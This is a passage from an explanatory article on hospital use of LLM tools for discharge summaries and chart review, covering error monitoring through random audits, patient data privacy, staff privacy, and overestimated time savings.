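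Users also tend to report less once the novelty wears off. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a European university hospital. After a trial with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it in its first five months of hospital-wide use, mostly to find information and to get help with documentation. Use remained steady, but feedback fell below its level in the trial, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as user feedback.

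A drop in reported errors is therefore poor evidence that a tool has improved. Feedback is still worth collecting because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented freely on 147 summaries identified omissions 46 times and hallucinations five times. They also commented 27 times on the tool's limited capacity for text, which pointed the developers to a specific fault.

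To estimate how often errors occur, a hospital needs to choose summaries at random and check both the draft and the signed version against the record. Clinicians who checked 20 discharges a month for a year would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 1% of summaries, assuming they recognised it. Grolleau and colleagues propose using their jury of models for continuous monitoring, and Shah and colleagues ran automated fact checks on a 10% sample of ChatEHR sessions. Hospitals would still need the random human checks to find out what the software misses.

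### Protecting patient data

A discharge summary tool has to read some of a hospital's most sensitive information. Freiburg ran its model on the hospital's own computers, so no records went to an outside company. This helped it comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, but limited its choice of models. The one it used had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, which is tiny by current standards. Local processing doesn't always require a small model, though. Yuksel's hospital also kept its data in-house and ran Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

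Stanford instead gives staff access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through its own secure cloud system. The first version, SecureGPT, was separate from the EHR, so staff had to copy and paste text from patients' charts. Shah and colleagues report that this limited its use for summaries. An inconvenient tool also creates a privacy risk, because doctors who find the approved tool awkward may be tempted to paste records into a public chatbot.

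Privacy rules can also protect doctors. In Freiburg, labour and data protection law prevented the researchers from collecting individual doctors' workload and typing speed before the trial. Those figures would have strengthened the comparison between the groups. A hospital that plans to check who edits drafts carefully and who signs them unread will need to agree with its staff on what it may record and how it may use the results.

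### Whether saved time becomes extra work

The Stanford researchers warn that hospitals could cancel out the reduction in burnout by expecting doctors to see more patients, epocrates and TechTarget report. The danger is greater if managers rely on doctors' own estimates of the time saved. The pilot unit discharged about five patients a day, so its doctors together would gain about 15 minutes a day at the largest measured saving, 2.9 minutes per summary. If managers instead used the 15 minutes per summary that some doctors believed they were saving, they would calculate a gain of 80 minutes a day and might reasonably conclude that there was room for another patient or two.

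Doctors using other tools may also misjudge how much time they save. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, users of generative AI estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes of documentation a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of similar colleagues who didn't use it. Some of the saving may still be real, since busier people may be more likely to use AI.

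Financial estimates can have the same weakness. Shah and colleagues estimated that ChatEHR saved $6 million in its first year. For the chat window, they multiplied the number of users by the minutes saved per user and a median hourly salary. They call such savings "soft", because the hospital pays the same salaries and staff use the time for something else. If a hospital wants doctors to spend that time checking drafts or talking to patients like Mrs Hale, it has to leave the time free in their schedules.
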